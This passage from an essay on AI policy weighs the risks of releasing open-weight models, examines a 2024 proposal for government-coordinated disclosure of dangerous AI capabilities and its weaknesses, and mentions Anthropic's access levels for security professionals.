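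One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, which would make the benefits much smaller. The author concedes that the benefits are uncertain and doesn't campaign for release. The author says a company that released such a model would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. Whichever estimate is right, 100,000 expected deaths a year is too much for one company to impose on everybody else, and that is a good reason to take the decision away from the company.

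*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more modest arrangement for the United States, based loosely on how people report software flaws. Whoever finds a dangerous capability in an AI model would report it to a government coordinator, and some reports would be compulsory. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can act on the danger, giving them as long as possible to respond before the public heard. Congress would appoint the coordinator, and each kind of danger would have an agency responsible for it.

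For the laboratory's system, this would mean telling the defenders first, with an outside coordinator choosing who they are. The coordinator might include a hospital regulator that the laboratory would never have put on its own list. The coordinator could also notice that three companies had reported the same ability within a month. None of the companies would know this on its own, and it would be a sign that secrecy wasn't going to last.

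The proposal has several difficulties, some of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has a precise definition of a dual-use capability, so companies might report too little, or overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid being sued. The reporting rules the proposal was meant to build on came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A central file of dangerous abilities would be an obvious target for thieves. And the scheme mainly gives defenders time to prepare, and the developer could still release a model before they were ready.

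A government that collects such reports has a reason to delay repairs if one of its agencies wants to break into foreign computers. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for years before it warned Microsoft. The coordinator should therefore be separate from the agencies that would exploit what it learns. It would also need the power to delay a release, or a company in a hurry could ignore it. Any delay would need a deadline and reasons that a court could examine. Without a deadline, officials would tend to delay too long, because people would blame them for an attack that followed a release they allowed, but hardly anyone would notice an attack that a delayed model would have prevented.

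Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run work like Project Glasswing. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access to its most capable models for security professionals. Security teams have to apply to the company for access.
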